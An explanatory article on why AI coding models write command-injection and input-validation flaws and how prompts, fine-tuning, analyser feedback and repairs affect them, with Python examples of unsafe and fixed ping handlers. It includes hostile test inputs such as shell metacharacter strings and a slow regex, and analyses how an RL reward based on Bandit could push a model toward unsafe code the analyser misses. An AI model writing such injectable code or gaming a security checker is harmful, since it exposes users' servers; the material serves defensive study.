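Within a language, a web framework's popularity makes almost no difference to the command injection rate. Django has more than five times as many stars as aiohttp, and both have a rate of 1%. This is expected, because a web framework has little to do with how a program starts `ps` or `convert`. The large differences are between languages.

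For input validation, the less popular frameworks did worse in Python and Go, but in JavaScript the most popular framework did worst and the least popular did best. These figures come from only two applications, so they can't support a firm conclusion.

The two studies therefore conflict less than they seem to. Vero and colleagues' statement covers all 13 of their flaw types together, and their results also show Go doing well on command injection. However, about 70% of the working Go programs that could have a cross-site scripting flaw did have one. It is hard to see why a lack of bad examples would prevent command injection but not this flaw. The design of Go's standard library is a simpler explanation for the zero.

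### What would settle the question

The best available explanation for the unsafe forms is that models learn them from public code. This would also explain why Copilot tends to continue in the style of the surrounding file, since public projects are often consistent in how careful they are. It doesn't by itself explain why a model leaves out a check that it would recommend when reviewing the same code. It also can't yet explain how often a model suggests a particular unsafe form, because nobody has measured how often that form appears in the training data.

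Researchers could start to measure this by taking an open collection such as The Stack v2, finding the programs that pass outside input to a command, and having people label a random sample from each language as safe or unsafe. They could do the same for other risky functions, such as `eval`, and then ask a model trained on that collection to write code for similar tasks. If the functions that people most often used unsafely were also the ones that the model most often used unsafely, the claim that the habit comes from public code would have much better support than a single high rate of unsafe use can give it. This would still be a correlation, since people and models might both use a form because it is convenient.

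A controlled experiment would have to change the training data. Researchers could prepare several copies of the same code collection in which, for instance, 20%, 50% or 80% of the shell calls with outside input were unsafe. They would need to rewrite calls rather than delete them, because a model that had seen fewer shell calls might avoid the shell. They would then train the same small model from scratch on each copy, give every version the same requests, and attack the resulting programs.

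If models learn the habit mainly from public code, the share of unsafe code in their output should rise steadily with the share in their training data. If it barely changes, the habit must have another main cause. Repeating the experiment after reinforcement learning on functional tests would show whether this later training preserves, weakens or strengthens the habit.

The same design could work for input validation, but only for one well-defined check at a time, such as whether a number is within the length of a list. A missing check leaves no text to count, so even to prepare the data, someone would have to decide where each program should have had one.

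Easier experiments wouldn't show how much of the habit comes from public code. It would be easy to automate swapping in corrected versions of the files that Jahanshahi and Mockus identified, but this would remove known vulnerabilities from only about one file in 4,400, and the effect might be too small to detect. Further training on secure examples can change what a finished model writes, but that doesn't show that the model learned the habit from earlier examples.

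## What makes the suggestions safer?

Several methods reduce command injection flaws in the code models write, but none has eliminated them across all models and programming languages. In a broad 2026 comparison, further training on secure examples worked better than any change to the prompt, although the examples covered the same tasks as the test. Inadequate input validation persisted with every method in that study. Models can also repair many flaws once the code is written, most reliably when a standard safe function can replace the unsafe one.

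### A reminder in the prompt

The easiest remedy is to mention security in the request. Vero and colleagues ran BaxBench with three versions of each prompt. The first didn't mention security. The second added a general reminder: "Make sure to follow best practices for security and avoid common vulnerabilities." The third also listed every kind of flaw that the attack scripts tested for, with MITRE's definition of each. For the process monitor, that list included command injection and code injection.

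The general reminder considerably raised the secure-pass rates of the three reasoning models, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but the other models didn't improve significantly. Vero and colleagues infer that a model needs strong reasoning to anticipate dangers not mentioned in the prompt.

Vero and colleagues found that a prompt listing every relevant flaw produced the highest secure-pass rate in every model they compared, but it generally lowered the number of working programs. One likely reason is that security code gives a model more chances to make mistakes. Secure programs were about 10% longer than exploitable ones in Express and Gin, though only 0.9% longer in aiohttp. Checks can also be too strict. Yu and colleagues found that a security reminder made some programs reject valid input. Few developers could write the full list, because they would have to know every relevant flaw in advance.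 Vero and colleagues included it to estimate the most that prompting alone could achieve.

Reminders made the biggest difference where a model could already write a safe solution. In the logging and forum scenarios, some models went from writing mostly insecure programs to writing almost entirely secure ones. For the calculator, Qwen2.5 72B wrote code that passed the visitor's sum to `eval` when it had no reminder. With specific security instructions, it wrote a longer version that accepts only arithmetic.

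Infosecurity Magazine's *Popular LLMs Found to Produce Vulnerable Code by Default* reports a similar test by the security company Backslash Security, which covered seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. GPT-4o wrote secure code in 10% of cases when the prompt didn't mention security, 20% when it asked for secure code, and 65% when it asked for the secure coding practices of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for web developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 60% to 100% when the prompt only asked for secure code. Five of the seven models still wrote some vulnerable code when the prompt mentioned security. Backslash found command injection flaws, but no SQL injection flaws, in the models' code.

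### Standing instructions for agents

Developers who use agents can put a security reminder in a file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which the agent reads before it starts work, but most don't. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a study that found security content in 14.8% of 2,303 such files. It also cites a study of 12,110 rule files for the Cursor editor, in which about 4.4% of the instructions concerned security.

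An instruction file is only text in the model's prompt, so nothing forces the agent to follow it. Permissions and sandboxes do enforce rules, but only on the agent's own actions. They can stop an agent from running a command on the developer's computer, but the agent can still write a web page that lets a visitor run one.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instructions keep agents from copying flaws that a project already contains. In one experiment, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 had to add a web application to a project that already contained other finished applications. The 96 tasks tested for seven kinds of flaw, including command injection and inadequate input validation. On average, the share of new applications that worked and were secure was 3.4% lower when the existing applications were insecure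 than when the project contained no other applications.

The effect was much larger in their other experiment, where agents filled in missing code in five real C and C++ projects. Each task had two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. The share of secure solutions was 35.4% lower on average when that code was insecure. These tasks concerned memory errors, and the similar code was a direct model for the missing code, which may explain the larger effect.

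A general security hint and a warning to be careful with existing code each reduced the copying, but neither stopped it. An instruction to follow the project's existing style made it worse. Endor Labs' results also suggest that a standing reminder isn't enough, since all its agents had one and still wrote many insecure solutions.

Cleaning up old code may therefore make new suggestions safer. Sun and colleagues found that secure neighbouring applications made new code more secure than it was in a project without any. Cloud CLI's developers did such a cleanup when they rewrote the other Git commands in the vulnerable file.

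### Training on secure examples

Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a small set of code examples. This makes the model more likely to suggest similar code, so nobody has to remember to put a security reminder in the prompt.

An early related method was SVEN, which *Large Language Models for Code* introduced in 2023. It left the model's weights unchanged and learned a small set of additional numbers that steer the model towards secure code. SafeCoder followed in 2024 and combined secure-coding examples with ordinary training in following instructions, so that the model would stay useful for other work. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues report that it improved security by about 30%. They also describe ProSec, which trains on artificial examples built around common flaws and did up to 25.2% better than training on SafeCoder's data. Such figures need to be read alongside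 functional test results, because programs that don't work can still be rated secure.

Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues then compared fine-tuning with three kinds of prompt on the same tasks. Their models were GPT-4.1, GPT-5, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each had to complete ten programs in Python, JavaScript, Java and Go. Every program targeted a different flaw, and the one for command injection came from the 2023 Copilot repeat, where the only such task was the ping handler. The models wrote ten samples of each program without help and ten more with each of these methods:

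- Insecure example: the prompt contains flawed code and an instruction not to write anything like it.
- Security checklist: the prompt lists good practices, such as validating input.
- Self-written instructions: the model writes a prompt for producing secure code, and the researchers add it to the task.
- Fine-tuning: the researchers train the model on 54 secure examples in the relevant language, then give it the original task.

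The table shows how much each method reduced the number of samples with at least one weakness, averaged over the models. Fine-tuning, the last method, covers four models because OpenAI didn't offer it for GPT-5.

| Method | Python | JavaScript | Java | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure example | 14% | −6% | 3% | 35% |
| Security checklist | 60% | 24% | 10% | 50% |
| Self-written instructions | 75% | 30% | 19% | 62% |
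| Fine-tuning | 80% | 51% | 41% | 87% |

Fine-tuning did best in every language. Across all four, it reduced the number of flawed samples by an average of 65%, compared with 46% for self-written instructions. The total of CodeQL's severity scores for all findings fell by 80% with fine-tuning and 60% with self-written instructions. The study's headline reduction of 82% is closer to the fall in total severity than to the fall in flawed samples.

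Including insecure examples in the prompt was the least effective method and slightly increased the number of flawed JavaScript samples. The researchers suspect that these examples reinforced the tendency to write such code, which would fit the evidence that models imitate nearby code.

Some of the gain in security came with a loss of working code. The researchers used GPT-6 Sol to write functional tests and ran them on programs generated before and after fine-tuning. In Go, where fine-tuning removed the largest share of flawed samples, the four models' average pass rate fell from 86% to 71%. In JavaScript it fell from 95% to 85%. It barely changed in Python and rose from 90% to 94% in Java. The study measured security and function separately, so it doesn't show how many programs were both secure and functional.

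### Why CWE-20 resisted

The same methods had very different effects on different flaws.

| Method | SQL injection | Command injection | CWE-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure example | Gone in four of five models | Down by less than 50% on average | Down by less than 50% |
| Security checklist | Gone in four of five models | Little gain on the task for Gemini 2.0 Flash | Down by less than 50% |
| Self-written instructions | Gone | Gone for GPT-4.1, little gain on the task for o4-mini | Down by less than 50% |
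| Fine-tuning | Gone in all four models | Down 82% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 89% for o4-mini | Down 33% for o4-mini |

Which method worked against command injection depended on the model. GPT-4.1's code no longer had the flaw when the model was given instructions it had written itself, but o4-mini improved little on the same task until the researchers fine-tuned it. The results showing little improvement include every weakness in that task's programs, so some of the remaining weaknesses may not have been command injection.

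The researchers attribute the poor results for CWE-20 to the difficulty of validating input correctly. A model can make an SQL query safe without any information about the application's purpose, but the code alone doesn't show which prices, quantities or hosts are acceptable.

The CWE-20 label is probably part of the problem too, since CodeQL can apply it even to a safe database call. If a model correctly replaces a query string with a prepared statement, the code may still keep that warning or gain a new one, so the low figures aren't proof that two-thirds or more of the dangerous omissions survived.

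### New flaws from attempted fixes

The methods also introduced types of weakness that were absent before, in about 20–23% of cases with the three prompts and 11% with fine-tuning, where a case is one scenario in one language for one model. For four of the five models, the most common new weakness was CWE-20, often as a side effect of code the model had added to clean or validate input. GPT-4.1 also introduced command injection into some programs that had not had it.

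All five models sometimes added a check that an attacker can use to slow down the server (CWE-1333). Here is a check of this kind for one part of a host name:

```python
re.fullmatch(r"([A-Za-z0-9]+-?)+", value)
```

The pattern accepts letters, digits and single hyphens, so it keeps shell characters out. However, if a visitor sends 30 letters followed by an exclamation mark, Python tries more than 500 million ways to divide the letters into the pattern's groups before it rejects the input. The `is_host` function doesn't have this problem because its pattern never puts one open-ended repetition inside another.

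Some of the new mistakes may be due to chance, because the study compared ten programs with ten different ones. If a model makes a certain mistake in 10% of programs and a method has no effect on it, there is still a 23% probability that the mistake is absent from the first ten programs and appears in the next ten.

### Training examples that matched the test

The fine-tuning examples covered the same ten scenarios as the test, and each set included several secure ways to complete the programs used in the test. The 89% fall in command injection for o4-mini could therefore partly reflect a memorized answer to one task.

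To test whether the benefit extends to other code, the researchers wrote new programs for three of the flaws: path traversal, SQL injection and poorly protected passwords. Much of the improvement carried over, but unevenly. Measured by severity, GPT-4.1's Python code improved by 83% on the new programs, compared with 74% on the originals, while DeepSeek's Java code improved by 61%, compared with 79%. None of the new programs tested command injection, so it isn't clear whether a model that has learned to write safe code for pinging a host would also write safe code for calling an image converter.

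Training on code from real projects has had smaller effects. Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on vulnerability fixes. According to Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues, this improved the security of generated code by about 6.4% in C and 5.4% in C++. The two studies used different languages and measures, but the gap between their results is a good reason not to expect an 80% reduction in an unfamiliar project.

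### Rewards for secure code

Reinforcement learning could make security part of the reward. *SecureCodeRL* bases 60% of the reward on functional tests and 40% on results from the analyser Bandit, so the security part would depend on what Bandit detects.

In the earlier example, 30% of the model's programs work but are unsafe, 20% work and are safe, and 50% are broken. A safe program scores 1. A broken one scores 0.4 if Bandit finds no flaw in it. An unsafe one scores 0.6 if Bandit detects the flaw and 1 if Bandit misses it. The table shows how much training pushes the model toward or away from each kind of program, calculated with the same formula as before.

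| Program | Push if Bandit detects the flaw | Push if Bandit misses the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Working and unsafe | +0.006 | +0.09 |
| Working and safe | +0.084 | +0.06 |
| Broken | −0.09 | −0.15 |

The safe program gains 14 times as much as the unsafe one if Bandit detects the flaw. If Bandit misses it, the unsafe program gains more, as it would if the reward depended only on functional tests. Such training could therefore reduce the use of `shell=True` while making missing checks more common.

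False alarms would cause a different problem. Bandit gives the repaired ping handler at least as many warnings as the unsafe one, so a reward based on the number of warnings could make the model more likely to use the shell. Exploit tests would be a better basis for the reward, but someone would have to write them for every training task.

### Sending the warning back to the model

GitHub's 2023 filter tried to block bad suggestions before developers saw them. A feedback loop instead has the model revise code it has already written. An analyser scans the code, a tool sends the analyser's warnings to the model, and the model rewrites the code. The process repeats until no warnings remain or the tool reaches a limit.

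Fu and colleagues tested one round of this with Copilot Chat. They tried three kinds of request on 90 files from GitHub projects, which contained 295 weaknesses in total.

| Request to Copilot Chat | Weaknesses fixed |
|---|---|
| The built-in `/fix` command | 57 (19%) |
| A question about whether the code is secure, with a request to fix it | 94 (32%) |
| The analysers' warnings, with a request to fix them | 163 (55%) |

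The study gives the last figure as 55.5%. The warnings helped most with flaws that a simple replacement can fix. Copilot Chat fixed 54 of 55 cases of predictable random numbers when it had the warnings, compared with five when it had only the `/fix` command. It fixed six of 42 code injection cases with or without the warnings, and none of the 15 command injection flaws, whatever the request.

That last result may understate how many repairs succeeded. The researchers scanned the new code with the same analysers, so a correct repair could still have triggered one of Bandit's warnings about harmless calls and been counted as a failure. In an automatic loop, such warnings would also repeatedly prompt the model to change code that was already safe.

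A loop also can't repair flaws that the analyser doesn't report. On one set of tasks in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, the analyser missed nearly every insecure program.

The model can instead review its own code without an analyser. When Sun and colleagues asked current agents to look for bugs in the vulnerable code they had written for the C and C++ projects, the agents found the flaw in 69.9% of cases. On these results, a review step is worth the extra time and computation, but it would miss about three flaws in ten. It might do better or worse on command injection, which this part of the study didn't cover. In a separate test, the researchers asked the agents to explain their choices, and in 76.5% of cases the explanations described following similar code elsewhere in the project.

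### Repairs that only remove the unsafe code

Finding a flaw doesn't guarantee a correct repair. Rashidi gave open models 21 short programs, each with one well-known vulnerability, and asked them to fix the security problem. A repair counted as successful only if a text search found the expected safe pattern and no longer found the unsafe one. By that standard, 101 of the 131 repairs (77%) succeeded, and success rates for individual models ranged from 52% to 90%.

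In 16% of the repairs, the model removed the unsafe pattern without adding the safe one. For example, a program that stops using an outdated password hash but stores passwords as plain text is less secure than before. A scanner that checks only for the old hash would pass it.

The ping handler could end up with a similar partial fix:

```python
host = host.replace(";", "")
result = subprocess.run("ping -c 1 " + host, shell=True,
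                        capture_output=True, text=True)
```

This version blocks attacks that use a semicolon but not those that use other shell characters. A search for `shell=True` would find the flaw, but it would miss the same flaw if the model had passed the string to `os.system` instead.

The models repaired 27 of 28 SQL injection cases and 10 of 13 command injection cases. They did worst on open redirects, where the program sends visitors to an address it hasn't checked (none of three), and on path traversal in Python (two of seven). Rashidi's explanation for the difference is that a model can swap one library call for another more easily than it can write a check that the original code didn't have.

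The results only partly support the idea that models make simple swaps more reliably than they add new checks. Models repaired four of five programs that fetched an address without checking it, a repair that requires a new check. They replaced an outdated password hash, which is a simple swap, in only seven of 14 programs outside Python. These counts are small, and a text search can reject a correct repair that uses an unexpected form, such as an argument list stored in a variable. It can also accept a repair that still allows argument injection.

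The success rate for command injection is much higher than Copilot Chat's, but the tests were very different. Rashidi tested newer models on short programs with one flaw each, while Fu and colleagues used files from real projects, many of which had several flaws.

### Why a safe function helps

Models now avoid and repair SQL injection more reliably than command injection. One likely reason is that database libraries offer a standard safe call, the parameterised query, which takes the query and the values separately:

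```python
cursor.execute("SELECT status FROM hosts WHERE name = ?", (host,))
```

The database treats `host` as a value whatever it contains. The model doesn't have to know where the value came from or what the application does, as long as it uses this form every time. (Placeholders can't stand for the names of tables or columns, so a program that takes those from a user still needs a check.)

The interface may not be the only reason. Backslash's researchers think the companies probably trained their models specifically to avoid SQL injection. But the differences between languages in BaxBench, such as the lack of command injection in Go, also suggest that the interface matters.

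An argument list is the nearest equivalent for commands, but it solves less of the problem because the program being called still interprets the input. A program that runs scripts, for example, will run any script named in the input. The developer has to understand how the program handles its input to know which values are dangerous.

Input validation has no standard safe call. A library can check whether a value is a whole number or a well-formed address, but not whether an order for 5,000 chairs is a mistake, because that rule has to come from someone who knows the application.

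Telling a model which function to use only sometimes helps. In a small experiment, Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues compared three models on three scenarios after adding instructions such as to use `secure_filename` for file paths. Severity fell by 70–73% in Python. In Java, the results ranged from 37% better to 12% worse, and instructions the models wrote themselves generally worked better.

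A project can also provide its own safe function, so that nobody has to build the command again:

```python
def ping_once(host):
    if not is_host(host):
        raise ValueError("Not a host name or address")
    return subprocess.run(["ping", "-c", "1", host],
                          capture_output=True, text=True)
```

Other parts of the program can then call `ping_once(host)`, which is shorter than any unsafe alternative. Agents tend to follow existing code, so they may well reuse this function, though Sun and colleagues tested neighbouring applications rather than helper functions like this one.

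### What to ask for when reviewing the ping handler

A reviewer can turn these differences into four questions about the ping handler. Only the last requires knowing what the page is for.

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the visitor's text reach a shell? | Read the call, and look for a list without `shell=True` |
| Can ping treat the text as an option? | Send `-V` |
| Does the check cover the whole value? | Send `com; echo hello`, which gets past a check that uses `match` |
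| Which computers may a visitor ping? | Ask whoever is responsible for the page |

The reviewer can ask the assistant to include the hostile inputs as a test:

```python
client = app.test_client()
for host in ["-V", "com; echo hello", "", "localhost"]:
    reply = client.get("/ping", query_string={"host": host})
    assert reply.status_code == 400, host
```

The handler with the `is_host` check rejects the first three values. The version that has the same check but runs a command string through a shell also rejects them, so telling the two apart still requires reading the call.

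The test then fails on `localhost`, because `is_host` accepts it. If the page is a tool for the company's own administrators, they may need to use `localhost`, and the reviewer should remove it from the test. If the page is public, the handler needs a list of permitted hosts, or a rule that looks up each name and refuses private addresses. An assistant can write either version once somebody has decided which hosts to allow.
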